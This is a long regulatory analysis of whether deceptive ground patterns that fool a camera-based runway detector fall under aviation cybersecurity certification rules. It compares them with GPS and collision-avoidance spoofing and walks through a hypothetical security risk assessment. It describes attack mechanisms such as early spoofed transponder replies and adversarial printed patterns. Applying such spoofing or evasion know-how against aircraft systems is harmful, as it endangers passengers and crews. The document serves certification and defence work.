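An attacker on the ground can make a false aircraft seem closer than the transmitter by replying early. A reply sent 28 microseconds early from 4.2 kilometres away would make the false aircraft seem to be right beside the real one.

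Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues built equipment fast enough to create false aircraft from up to 4.2 kilometres away (*On a Collision Course*, 2024). In laboratory tests on real avionics, the false aircraft triggered instructions to climb or descend. They also found that an attacker posing as a ground station could switch those instructions off. This second attack stops a function from working, as jamming does, but it uses a false message, so it would not count as jamming on the narrow reading.

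### Spoofing as a cyber threat

The FAA has moved towards classifying satellite spoofing as a security problem. Its 2024 notice lists GPS and satellite-based augmentation system "digital data" among possible sources of vulnerability. (Augmentation systems broadcast corrections that make satellite-derived positions more accurate.) The phrase "digital data" clearly covers false corrections sent by an attacker. It fits rebroadcast signals less well, because their data are genuine and only their timing is false. The list does not mention instrument landing signals, which are analog.

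U.S. law defines threats to the airspace as a whole more broadly. In *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which covers transportation, the definition of a "cyber threat" includes an "electronic attack", which covers the use of electromagnetic energy to hinder cyber operations, such as by jamming or spoofing. The definition of IUEI excludes jamming, but the two definitions can coexist because the one in Title 49 does not govern aircraft certification. A manufacturer's duties should therefore not be inferred from the word "cyber".

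GAO's reports also group the two techniques. In 2020, GAO listed flight data spoofing as a source of vulnerability in avionics, alongside unpatched software and insecure supply chains. Its July 2026 report listed jammed radio signals and false GPS data as possible results of cyber incidents. The report also listed the impersonation of ground stations to lower the sensitivity settings of avionics, which closely matches the second attack that Longo and colleagues demonstrated.

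The July report found that the FAA's current and proposed certification processes were consistent with all the key practices GAO had identified for reducing cybersecurity risk. GAO's September 2026 report was more critical, finding that the FAA had identified spoofing, jamming and other threats to the radio spectrum but had not finished assessing their risks or the measures needed against them. The agency also had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

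These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the FAA's work. In July, GAO compared the certification process with general cybersecurity practices, and in September it examined how the FAA manages threats to the signals that aircraft and controllers share. A manufacturer could follow an approved certification process while the FAA's work on spoofing remained unfinished. This weakens the argument that the exclusion clause is harmless because someone else handles the threats it leaves out.

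The September report also described false text messages. The systems that carry messages between pilots and controllers have weak authentication, so an attacker could send a crew a fraudulent cancellation of their clearance. This should count as IUEI on either reading of the exclusion clause, provided the wide reading makes its exception for data, because the attacker uses radio only to deliver the message and the harm comes from its content.

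### Receiver standards and operating advice

No authority appears to have published a requirement that applicants assess satellite spoofing as IUEI. Regulators have mostly left spoofing to the committees that write receiver standards, and have meanwhile advised airlines on how to cope with it.

The working group set out this arrangement in 2016. It wrote that manufacturers should not have to address the security of communication, navigation and surveillance systems "on an ad hoc basis for each certification". Instead, the committees responsible for each type of equipment should add security requirements when they update its standard, because these systems depend on shared signals. A manufacturer has no control over a satellite signal, and changing how its receiver handles that signal might make the receiver incompatible with the system.

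The group's method for deciding which equipment needs protection had a similar effect. The group suggested asking what electrical and radio interfaces a piece of equipment has with government and non-government systems outside the aircraft. But it noted that some regulators exclude connections to government systems, whose security they accept by other means, and its follow-up questions covered only non-government connections. The American government runs GPS, so a GPS receiver could be excluded early. A camera would not appear in the answers at all, because the questions do not cover light.

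RTCA's Special Committee 159 handled the work on satellite navigation. In March 2015, at the FAA's request, RTCA told the committee that new receiver standards should address intentional interference and spoofing "to the extent practicable". Three months later, the FAA asked for a broader task covering cybersecurity in general. Industry refused, preferring to concentrate on interference and spoofing, the two known weaknesses, and the working group agreed. The scenarios studied included small jammers that drivers carry to avoid being tracked, unplanned interference from military equipment, and capable attackers who send false signals.

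Europe followed the same approach. In its draft of AMC 20-42, EASA wrote that the guidance also covered the certification of services such as traffic management and data links. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association asked EASA to remove those words because separate groups were already reviewing the standards for data links, GPS and aircraft surveillance. It warned that the wording might confuse applicants about what they had to do. EASA accepted the change.

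EASA came closer to addressing outside signals in a reply to the European Cockpit Association, which wanted each security assessment to extend to connected systems. EASA agreed in principle but rejected the change. It explained that its method already requires an applicant to define a security environment that includes connected systems, even though the manufacturer does not control some of them, such as the "signal in space" from a satellite. The manufacturer does not control the ground below an approach path either, so by analogy, an applicant might have to describe the ground as part of the environment but would not have to protect it.

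The FAA's Safety Alert for Operators 24002 (2024) and EASA's Safety Information Bulletin 2022-02, which the agency has revised several times, give operators more direct advice on recognizing interference with satellite navigation, training crews for it and falling back on other navigation aids. They treat jamming and spoofing as hazards of flying in certain regions and do not require manufacturers to reopen their security assessments.

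The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded similarly to the collision-avoidance attacks. In January 2025 it published an advisory on both weaknesses and gave them entries in the public catalogue of computer vulnerabilities. Operators could fix the ground-station weakness by upgrading to a transponder that meets a newer RTCA standard or to a newer collision-avoidance system. The agency had no remedy for the false-aircraft weakness, but considered either attack unlikely outside a laboratory. Both weaknesses were in the system's published design, so no manufacturer could have removed them without departing from the standard.

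Spoofing may still fall within the definition. The working group included spoofing in its examples of IUEI and, in the same report, referred satellite spoofing to a receiver committee. The simplest explanation is that the group considered spoofing a security threat but did not think individual aircraft manufacturers should deal with it. This interpretation is uncertain because the group's example involved deceiving "an authorized user" and may have referred to computer networks.

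Regulators may not require manufacturers to assess satellite spoofing for each aircraft because the signal is shared and a committee is working on the receivers. If so, the precedent supports including painted patterns meant to fool a learned detector more than excluding them, because neither reason applies. The detector's manufacturer chooses the training images and can change the software, and no standards committee appears to have a comparable task for deceptive scenes.

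### From a false signal to a false scene

Radio spoofing differs most from a painted pattern in authentication. A radio navigation signal has a known sender and a published format, so the sender can add a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but any receiver can check. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast such signatures. The working group reported that similar signatures were under consideration for augmentation messages and for a newer GPS signal. A receiver that checks signatures can tell an authorized message from an unauthorized one without anyone having to interpret the designer's intentions.

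Adding signatures to existing systems is slow. ICAO warned in 2011 that it would be difficult to distribute encryption keys to the many receivers of ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions. A 2016 FAA strategy called for a standard for authenticating position data and clearances, to be in use between about 2021 and 2030. In September 2026, GAO still reported weak authentication in text messages between pilots and controllers.

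A field has no sender, so there is nothing to sign. An airport could paint a signed code on the runway, but an attacker could photograph it and place an exact copy somewhere else. The signature would still be valid because it proves who wrote the message, not where the copy is. Attackers exploit the same weakness when they rebroadcast satellite signals. A receiver can sometimes detect a rebroadcast by its timing, but a painted code has no timing to check.

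The instrument landing system is a closer precedent than GPS. Its receiver compares the strength of two tones, much as a camera measures brightness and colour, and has no position message to authenticate. When an attacker transmits false tones, the receiver measures them correctly but the needle gives a false indication. No regulator appears to have ruled that this is IUEI. If one did, a manufacturer could no longer exclude a painted pattern merely because it is analog or because the sensor worked properly.

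Even then, the manufacturer could point to a legal difference. Only a licensed station may transmit on a landing system's frequency, so a false signal is unauthorized in the ordinary sense of the word. People need no such licence to place objects on open ground, so whether a scene is unauthorized depends on less certain arguments about what the detector's designer intended.

Defences based on comparison are better suited to learned detectors than authentication is. The working group described plans to check satellite positions against independent sources. For ADS-B, the FAA kept its radars and also compares the times at which a broadcast reaches different ground stations, which can show that it did not come from the position it reports. A landing system could compare the runway position from its camera with the position calculated from satellite navigation and an airport database. If the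 two differed by 50 metres, the system could warn the crew or break off the approach without identifying the cause.

The comparison works only if the second source is available and correct. Cameras are useful partly because they can still guide an aircraft when satellite navigation is jammed or false. On such an approach, the usual check on the detector would be missing or wrong, so a pattern on the ground meant to fool it would be harder to catch.

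## A security risk assessment of a deceived detector, step by step

Suppose a regulator decides that the pattern on the ground is IUEI and asks the runway detector's manufacturer for a security assessment. The manufacturer could follow the steps in EASA's AMC 20-42, starting with the security environment and the assets.

Most of what is publicly known about the detailed methods in DO-356A/ED-203A comes from regulators' guidance, a similar standard for small aeroplanes, committee minutes and engineers who use the methods. In the example below, the detector guides an automatic landing in poor visibility.

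### The ground as part of the security environment

The security environment is a set of assumptions about the people, organisations and outside systems that interact with the aircraft. The manufacturer might assume, for example, that the airline controls who can log in to a maintenance laptop. For the camera, it has to make an assumption about who can walk onto the land under the approach path. Writing this assumption down is useful because land beyond the airport fence is often open to almost anyone.

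Finding someone responsible for that land is harder. According to RTCA's *March 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes Final* (2025), an EASA official told the standards committees that applicants should be able to claim credit for existing controls outside the certified product. Airport patrols might count as such a control, but they usually stop at the airport boundary, and a farmer's field beyond it has no security programme.

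The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020) is a guide to certifying military aircraft that draws on DO-326A. It says that if an interface outside the manufacturer's contract could create a risk, the manufacturer should either address the risk or inform the customer. The detector's manufacturer could therefore fall back on warning airlines that someone might arrange the ground to fool it. An airline could then restrict where it uses the system, though it has no more control over the field than the manufacturer does.

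Listing the assets is easier. The *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* counts functions, data and information as assets, so the landing guidance and the runway position both qualify. The trained detector also qualifies, since a leaked copy would make attacks easier. Ordinary information security has good methods for protecting a file, and the manufacturer could use them here whether or not the standard covers physical signals that enter through a camera lens.

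### The attack written as a threat scenario

The methods document describes each attack as a threat scenario. According to *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, a scenario mainly consists of an origin, vulnerabilities, attack paths, any security measures and the resulting threat conditions. The table lists these parts for two attacks that produce the same error.

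| Part of the scenario | Altered frames on the aircraft's network | Pattern on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An intruder with a route into the network | A person with a cloth and access to the land |
| Vulnerability | A weak password or an open connection | The detector's response to certain patterns |
| Attack path | From a laptop or the cabin, through several systems, to the camera data | From the ground to the lens, as light |
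| Security measures on the path | Firewalls, authentication, separate networks | None before the detector |
| Threat condition | False runway position during landing | False runway position during landing |

The pattern on the cloth fits the format, but its attack path gives an analyst little to examine. *Pen testing avionics under ED-203A* (Lomas, 2025), a security tester's account of the method, describes dividing the equipment into assets and interfaces, such as USB and Ethernet ports. The analyst then calculates every route from one system to the next to find where another barrier would help most. The cloth's route has only one step, and a barrier there would also block the camera's view.

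An analyst might also overlook the attack route entirely. ASTM's practice says that the attack path typically comes from the data flow diagram, and for a camera that diagram may well start behind the lens. The Italian Ministry of Defence lists types of attack to consider when no threat intelligence is available, including malware, modified firmware, data injection and misuse of communication links. Data injection is the closest to a deceptive scene, but an analyst could easily work through the whole list without considering such a scene.

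The same guide describes a method that would probably work better. The analyst assumes that the unwanted event has happened and works backwards through its possible causes. Here, the aircraft touched down beside the runway because the guidance system followed a false position reported by the detector. Either someone altered the frames or the detector misread genuine ones. The analyst can find the cloth by following the second possibility, provided they ask whether someone could have caused the misreading on purpose and don't leave it to the safety team.

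### Consequences for safety

This step is fairly straightforward for the pattern. Safety engineers will already have rated the severity of a missing runway position and a wrong one in the functional hazard assessment, the first stage of the safety process that *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) summarises. The security team can reuse those ratings. If the detector stops detecting the runway, the crew can break off the approach, which adds to their workload. A wrong position close to the ground, with no warning, could be catastrophic.

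The severity of the effect determines how much assessment is needed. Lomas explains that ED-203A must cover threat conditions rated "major" or worse, where "major" means reducing safety margins or increasing workload. Under ASTM's practice for small aeroplanes, an applicant can stop after a preliminary assessment if the worst effect is major.

Severities taken from a safety assessment may understate how long an attack lasts. A random error might hide the runway from one aircraft, but a cloth could hide it from every aircraft with the same detector until somebody removes the cloth. Each abandoned approach might be classed only as major, but there could be dozens in an evening. At the March 2025 meeting, Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace pointed out that the FAA reserves the term "unsafe condition" for hazardous and catastrophic situations, while EASA also includes frequent major ones. A cloth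 that only hid the runway might therefore count as an unsafe condition for EASA but not for the FAA.

### Levels of threat and levels of assurance

The level of threat reflects how easily an attacker could succeed. Lomas lists three things that go into the score, and the manufacturer could assess the cloth on each:

- **Preparation** covers the knowledge an attacker needs. A proprietary detector might require inside help, but if the manufacturer started from a published model, much of the knowledge is public.
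- **The window of opportunity** looks narrow because the attack works only during an approach. But the attacker can leave the cloth in place and doesn't have to be there when an aircraft arrives.
- **Execution** covers skill and equipment. Computing the pattern takes an expert, while printing it and laying it out do not.

The analyst then scores the effective protection from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). Protection against the cloth would probably score somewhere in the middle. That score would mostly reflect how difficult it still is to make a printed pattern that fools a detector on a moving aircraft, and it could drop suddenly if somebody published a pattern that worked. The manufacturer has no control over this, whereas much of the score for a network attack reflects barriers that the manufacturer built.

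Under the Italian guide, the analyst rates the attacker's capability and the system's exposure separately, then reads the likelihood from a grid. If exposure is very high, the likelihood is "likely" for even the least capable attacker and "frequent" for one of medium capability. If exposure is low, the likelihoods for the same two attackers are "unlikely" and "remote". The result for the cloth therefore depends heavily on how the analyst rates the camera's exposure. A camera that looks at open land seems very exposed, but the guide suggests that the exposure rating should also reflect the system's architecture and safety mechanisms, so a manufacturer with a good second sensor could argue for a low rating.

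A security assurance level (SAL) describes how much confidence the evidence supports in a security measure, such as a firewall. The applicant assigns the level, which runs from 0 to 3, and a higher level requires the developer to meet more objectives. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* counts 39 of these objectives in ED-203A, of which 32 apply to individual pieces of software or hardware. No security measure exists yet for the cloth, so the applicant has to add one or persuade the regulator that an existing part of the system counts as one.

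### Whether the risk is acceptable

ASTM's practice calls for moderate protection against a major threat condition, high protection against a hazardous one and very high protection against a catastrophic one. With the regulator's agreement, moderate protection can be enough for the smallest aeroplanes even if the effect is catastrophic. Very high protection requires layers, so that no single attack or technique can defeat them all.

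The Italian Ministry of Defence has a similar but blunter rule that no single vulnerability may lead to a catastrophic event. A detector that misreads a certain pattern has a vulnerability, so if an automatic landing depends on that detector alone, the design breaks the rule however difficult the attack is. The manufacturer has to add something that still works when the detector is wrong.

### Independent sensors as a second layer

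The obvious measure to add is another source of position. ASTM's practice requires layered measures to be independent, diverse and isolated. Independent measures work without each other's inputs, and isolated ones don't pass an attack on to each other. Engineers judge diversity by comparing the measures' design and technology and checking whether they share a "vulnerability to the same attack".

This last test suits deceptive scenes well. Two cameras running copies of the same detector might pass the tests of independence and isolation, yet one cloth could fool both. Two different detectors would be better, but some patterns fool more than one detector. An inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements, is a much stronger check because nothing on the ground affects it, though its errors grow with time.

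Satellite navigation is also diverse in this sense, but the security documents treat it separately. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, reproduces a scope statement for DO-356 that excludes navigation services managed by national agencies, including GPS. ASTM's practice also exempts satellite navigation from aircraft-specific evaluation. A manufacturer could therefore protect the detector with a signal whose own security the assessment does not check. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend voting between redundant sensors as a defence for lidar and radar, but they also list attacks that span several sensors as a threat to the same equipment.

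A second sensor might not earn a security assurance level (SAL). ASTM's practice allows existing system functions to serve as security measures, but the treatment of measures that are not security functions was less settled while DO-356A was being drafted. In RTCA's *SC 216 Sept 2017 Summary* (2017), a Thales representative objects that the draft's objectives for SAL 2 seemed to apply only to security functions, and asks for a way to address stronger interfaces in older software. A detector trained to resist deception raises the same difficulty, because its purpose is to find runways and resisting deception is part of doing that well.

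Safety and security engineers may also grade the same software differently. Safety engineers assign a design assurance level, from A for the most critical software to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. RTCA's *December 2023 Plenary WG72 SC216 Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that the FAA wanted a separate security designation because some level E software contains important security measures. The software that compares the camera's position with another source might be a milder example. A safety engineer might give it a fairly low level because nothing happens if it fails during a normal landing, but the landing depends on it during an attack. The Italian guide avoids this mismatch by requiring a design assurance level at least as high as the security one.

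The committees also disagree about how many layers are enough. The March 2025 minutes mention SAL 3 plus SAL 1 for hazardous threat conditions, and a dispute about whether major ones should need SAL 2 plus SAL 1. Matthieu Willm of Dassault Aviation argued that the real objective is to survive the loss of one or more measures, and that independence is only a means to that end. His version would suit the detector because it leads assessors to ask what happens when a scene fools it.

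In RTCA's *September 2023 Plenary WG72 SC216 Meeting Minutes* (2023), the American trade body AIA offered two ways to settle the matter. Companies could justify any decision not to use several layers, or the committees could provide what AIA called "SAL-gebra", apparently rules for combining levels. Such rules would have to assume that an attacker who defeats one measure still faces the full difficulty of the next, which is not true when a single scene fools two sensors at once.

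The answers to industry questions in EUROCAE's *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026) may clarify such points, but they do not affect compliance.

Pilots might also count as a layer. At the March 2025 meeting, the EASA official was open to recognising SAL 1 for non-technical measures. Schwindt objected that the levels were designed for technical solutions only. Ben Nagel, a consultant, suggested accepting physical and operational controls if there was evidence that they worked. For the detector, that evidence could come from simulator trials that give crews false guidance at various heights and visibilities and measure how often they notice in time.

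### Testing from the attacker's side

Ordinary verification checks that a system meets its requirements. ED-203A adds refutation, in which testers start from the attack scenarios and look for vulnerabilities, whether or not a requirement covers them. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* notes that the usual software standard, DO-178C, has no equivalent. Refutation suits a learned detector because the requirements are unlikely to describe the pattern that fools it.

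Robustness testing fits less well. Under ASTM's practice, testers supply invalid and out-of-range inputs and simulate system failures. An image of a cloth in a field is a valid input with every pixel value in the normal range, so a detector could reject all malformed images and still misread this one.

Refutation also normally starts from the hypothesis that a design has no vulnerabilities. Engineers already have good reason to think this is false for a learned detector, so a skilled team with enough time will probably find a pattern that fools the detector, at least on a computer. If the team finds none, the result covers only the patterns, viewpoints and lighting it tried, because no finite test can cover every scene.

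The manufacturer could instead match the test to the level of threat. It might give an expert team a copy of the detector and three months to produce their best printed patterns, then fly over them. If the team failed to fool the detector, that would be evidence that it can resist attackers with similar resources, but little evidence that it can resist a better-funded group or a method invented later. The regulator would have to decide in advance how much testing effort is enough, and aviation has no agreed figure for this.

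### Weaknesses discovered in service

After delivery, EASA expects operators to report information security occurrences to the designer. But a crew that loses the runway in mist and goes around will probably blame the mist. Even if the designer suspects an attack, the cloth may be gone before anyone investigates. Saved camera frames would help a great deal, and ASTM's practice recommends a policy for gathering data from affected systems after an incident.

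If a newly published attack makes the risk unacceptable, the designer must tell operators and the authority how to reduce it. Engineers can often fix a conventional software flaw by changing a small part of the code, but fixing a learned detector may require retraining it on examples of the attack, which changes weights throughout the network. The designer can't assume that the retrained detector still recognises every runway the old one did, so it has to repeat much of the safety testing before the authority approves the change.

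The security rules for changes do not fit retraining very well. AIA's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report* explains that European guidance classes a change as major if it introduces a potential for unauthorized electronic access. Retraining opens no new access, so it would not be major on that basis, although it might be major because of its effect on safety.

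According to AIA, DO-326A bases the documents required for a change on the severity of the product's threat conditions. Other change assessments look at what the change does and how far its effects spread. Under DO-326A, a small correction to a landing detector could therefore require the same documents as a complete replacement. The committees took up AIA's recommendations for the "B" edition. In RTCA's *June 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes Approved* (2025), EASA reports that it was revising AMC 20-42 to recognise that edition and add guidance on changes, and that it had no planned release date.

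Until the regulator approves the retrained detector, the airline has to keep flying with the old one or stop using it. The quickest response would probably be a temporary restriction, such as requiring the crew to see the runway from a greater height.

### What the ordinary safety assessment misses

Now suppose the pattern is not IUEI, so only the ordinary safety assessment applies. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", a phrase that *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) also uses. For simplicity, the following hypothetical calculation applies the usual limit of one in a billion flight hours to each approach and treats any failure of both channels as catastrophic.

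The landing system has two independent channels, each of which misses the runway once in 100,000 approaches. By chance, both miss on the same approach once in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the limit. Now add an attacker. Let $f$ be the share of approaches on which somebody has arranged a deceptive scene, and $c$ the probability that the scene defeats both channels. The total is approximately

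$$P = (10^{-5})^2 + f\,c$$

If $c$ is 0.3, then keeping $P$ below $10^{-9}$ requires

$$f < \frac{10^{-9}-10^{-10}}{0.3} = 3\times10^{-9}$$

Attempts must therefore stay rarer than about one in 330 million approaches. The table shows how the limit changes with $c$, for a hypothetical fleet making 10 million approaches a year.

| Probability that one scene defeats both channels | Highest tolerable frequency of attempts | For the imaginary fleet |
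|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | One in 330 million approaches | One approach in 33 years |
| 0.01 | One in 11 million | About one approach a year |
| 0.0001 | One in 110,000 | About 90 approaches a year |

These figures refer to affected approaches, not attackers. If a cloth stays in place for 50 approaches, a single attacker affects as many approaches as the first row allows in more than 1,600 years. Averaging the risk over a two-hour flight would roughly double the tolerable frequency, which makes little difference.

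Safety engineers do look for causes that could affect both channels, such as fog or a shared power supply, and they can measure the frequencies of those causes. The ordinary assessment leaves out the attacker, which is equivalent to setting $f$ to zero, so its result is one in 10 billion. That figure is correct for chance failures, but it is also the one most likely to lead someone to believe that the design is safe.

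### Why nobody can supply the missing frequency

A manufacturer might try to estimate $f$ from experience. If nobody attacks during $N$ approaches, the manufacturer can use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about $3/N$. Showing that attempts are rarer than three in a billion would therefore require a billion approaches without an attack, which would take the imaginary fleet 100 years.

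Even that record would not settle the question, because the rule only works if the rate stays the same. The Italian Ministry of Defence explains that a cyberattack is the act of an intelligent agent, who chooses the time and the method, rather than a random process. Attempts on the detector might stay at zero for decades and then become common within a month, for example after somebody publishes an article about the attack.

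The Italian guide nevertheless tries to fit attacks into the failure calculation. It adds a margin to the number of catastrophic events that engineers assume for each type of aircraft. Where no statistics exist, it suggests 10% for large aeroplanes and 15% for combat aircraft. A fixed margin makes some allowance for attacks, but the allowance is the same whether anyone or almost nobody can fool the detector.

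Security assessors avoid this problem by using levels, because they can investigate how difficult an attack is but not whether attempts will occur three times in a billion approaches. However, a level can't go into the equation above, because an engineer can't add "high protection" to a failure rate of one in 10 billion. The manufacturer therefore has to report the two results side by side, and the regulator has to judge them together.

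### When other safeguards already contain the hazard

A manufacturer could object that no airline would let a camera land an aircraft unsupervised. The system will compare the camera with other sensors, the crew will watch the approach, and the approval will limit the airports and weather in which the crew may use the system. The manufacturer needs these safeguards anyway for glare, snow and worn markings. If the safeguards catch the detector's natural errors, they should also catch most errors an attacker causes, without a separate security assessment.

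This is a good argument for some designs, and the bottom row of the table is close to what the manufacturer has in mind. If the second channel measures something that a scene on the ground can't change, $c$ becomes very small and the system can tolerate far more attempts. The second channel must be available, be accurate enough to reveal a dangerous error, and have the authority to stop the landing. If the comparison only alerts the crew, they must have time to react.

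Crew monitoring can have a large effect in clear weather. Suppose pilots notice and correct 99% of the false positions that get past both channels. The tolerable frequency in the first row then rises a hundredfold, to about one in 3.3 million approaches. In fog, the crew may not see the runway until a few seconds before touchdown, if at all, so the 99% no longer applies. Poor visibility is also when an airline would most want an automatic landing. A drone may have no crew monitoring.

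Limits on use are the most dependable of the three because they don't require anyone to detect the deception. A regulator could approve the camera only as an aid when the crew can already see the runway, or only at airports with another working landing system. As long as the camera only supplements the crew or the other system, a false report from the detector would be a nuisance. That protection would be lost if the manufacturer later got the limit removed by citing millions of uneventful landings. Those landings would be good evidence of how the detector handles glare and snow, but they would provide almost no evidence of how it handles an attack.

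The objection therefore holds when a safeguard works against a scene designed to defeat it, and the manufacturer can find out whether it does only by considering such a scene. A safety assessment might show that the two channels fail independently in every kind of weather, but if deception is outside the security rules, those rules don't require the manufacturer to check whether one cloth could fool both.

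## Other civil and military rules on deceptive inputs

If the pattern beside the runway is not IUEI, a manufacturer might still have to deal with it under rules written for machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes two ways of developing such rules. EASA is writing general guidance first, while the FAA is learning from individual projects before setting broader standards. Neither approach has yet produced a general legal requirement for learned detectors.

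EASA (2026) listed its documents and their dates in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. The main industry standard is still a draft, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. The table shows each document's status and how it handles security.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Legal force | Treatment of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI concept paper | Issue 02 published March 2024; Issue 03 proposed 3 June 2026 | Guidance, though EASA can apply it to a particular design | Issue 02 refers airborne systems to AMC 20-42 |
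| EASA's rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed 10 November 2025 | None until EASA adopts it | Not mentioned in EASA's summary |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 | None unless a regulator recognizes it | Outside the scope of the first issue |
| FAA's AI safety roadmap | Published 2024 | A strategy, with no force of its own | Left to existing rules, by implication |

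### Evasion attacks in EASA's guidance

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper comes close to describing the runway attack. Under objective IS-01, applicants should identify information security risks that affect safety, including those that machine learning introduces. EASA suggests considering "evasion" attacks, in which an attacker makes small changes to a model's inputs that cause large changes in its outputs. It also lists poisoned training data and "oracle" attacks, in which someone feeds a model chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare for evasion. Under two further objectives, applicants should document their defences and verify that they work.

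A cloth is not a small change in the mathematical sense, but EASA probably did not mean to limit evasion to edited image files. It took its list of threats from *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which illustrates evasion with images projected onto a house that make a driverless car brake.

The concept paper is therefore good evidence that EASA's AI specialists regard a deceptive scene as an information security risk. For airborne systems, however, it refers applicants to AMC 20-42, adapted for machine learning, and so to the definition of IUEI.

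EASA probably meant its listing of evasion to include attackers who cannot reach the aircraft's data, since evasion is most useful to them and EASA would otherwise have had little reason to list it. A manufacturer could argue that evasion matters only when it is also IUEI, as when an intruder alters camera frames on the aircraft's network. But such an intruder has little need for evasion, since they could replace the whole picture or send a false runway position directly.

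The concept paper is only guidance, so it cannot widen a definition that a certification requirement depends on. It can still affect individual aircraft because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA bases special conditions and certification review items on the paper's objectives, and these settle how a particular project will comply. Several manufacturers had already applied on this basis, and the first approvals were expected by the end of 2025.

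The paper also offers a way to test for deception without first deciding whether it is IUEI. Its "learning assurance" is the work an applicant does to show that a model performs well enough, copes with new data and is robust. Its security section refers to one of the learning assurance methods for checking adversarial cases. A manufacturer could test a runway detector against deceptive patterns as part of this work on the model's quality. This would not trigger the other duties that follow from a security classification, such as watching for new attacks after delivery.

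EASA's safety guidance is less suited to an attacker. It divides the sources of uncertainty in a model into two kinds:

- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from missing knowledge, such as gaps in the training data. Engineers can reduce it by adding examples.
- **Aleatory uncertainty** comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise.

Adding examples of a pattern the detector has never seen would help, so the problem looks like a gap in the training data. But unlike glare or snow, an attacker can respond by computing a different pattern for the retrained detector.

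In its guidance, EASA also expects monitoring for inputs outside the conditions the model was designed for. A cloth in a field on a clear day might be within those conditions, since the weather, distance and viewing angle are all normal. EASA acknowledges that this monitoring is much harder for images than for simpler data.

The agency writes that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a machine learning application may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants these applications to fail safely under an unforeseen attack.

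At first, EASA will also accept only applications whose machine learning parts contain no items at design assurance levels A or B, the two most critical. This rules out a detector that could cause a catastrophe on its own, including the most dangerous version of the runway case. EASA intends to revisit the limit as it gains experience.

### EASA's later proposals

NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA's summary, it responds to the section of the EU's AI Act on requirements for high-risk systems. That section includes a provision on adversarial inputs, so specifications that follow it closely would have to address them. The terms of reference for the rulemaking list all related certification specifications among the decisions EASA intends to amend. EASA could therefore use this work to supplement the IUEI rule, though nothing in the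 summary suggests that it plans to.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's September list of its recent work included only the first proposal.

Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. In its conference paper, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage cyber threats and misuse after deployment. Its four themes for trustworthy AI are assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics, with no separate theme for security.

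### The industry standard and the FAA's roadmap

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers the development of aviation systems that use machine learning. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, at assurance levels no higher than C.

The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), list information security as out of scope for that issue and state that sensors and other supporting hardware are "treated as random hardware". This presumably means engineers consider how often a sensor fails by chance, as they would for a memory chip. That analysis would not account for the cloth, because the camera has not failed. Another slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds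 and error acceptance", so a detector could pass even if it makes the mistake an attacker wants.

The Aerospace Industries Association had warned the committee about security well before this, in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). It objected that standards bodies were protecting machine learning against accidental errors but not deliberate attacks. It argued that certification might be impossible without security guidance, and urged the committee to include some in the first issue. It also judged that DO-326A and DO-356A were useful for securing the software on an aircraft but would be "insufficient for complete protection of the aircraft".

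The association's account of the threats covers poisoned or biased training data, extracting models to reverse engineer them, and conditions that make a system bypass its model. It does not mention deceptive scenes. The association expects existing processes to deal with most flaws in code that handles outside inputs. Its specialists wanted more security than the standard offered, but they focused mostly on the training data and the model itself.

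In July 2025 the European half of the committee approved a subgroup on information security, which planned to start by identifying gaps. Its work will come too late for the first issue. Publication has slipped from its June 2026 target, and EUROCAE's annual report that month still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The delay is not very surprising, since SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

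The FAA's roadmap relies partly on this kind of industry standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize the roadmap's seven principles, which include working within the existing aviation framework, introducing AI gradually and starting with lower-risk uses. None concerns attackers. The Aerospace Industries Association noted that the draft roadmap, unlike EASA's, did not specifically address cybersecurity. An American manufacturer looking for rules on deception would find a machine learning standard that omits security and an existing framework that depends on the definition of IUEI.

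An early FAA project shows how a more specific requirement might arise. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network's design, intended use and training data, and provided test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA then recorded the agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, which settles a novel question for a particular project. In their account of the project, Bezzecchi and colleagues do not discuss deliberate deception. That omission seems acceptable for low-criticality advice that a pilot can ignore, but for a runway detector the FAA could use the same procedure to require tests against deceptive scenes.

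### Article 15 of the AI Act

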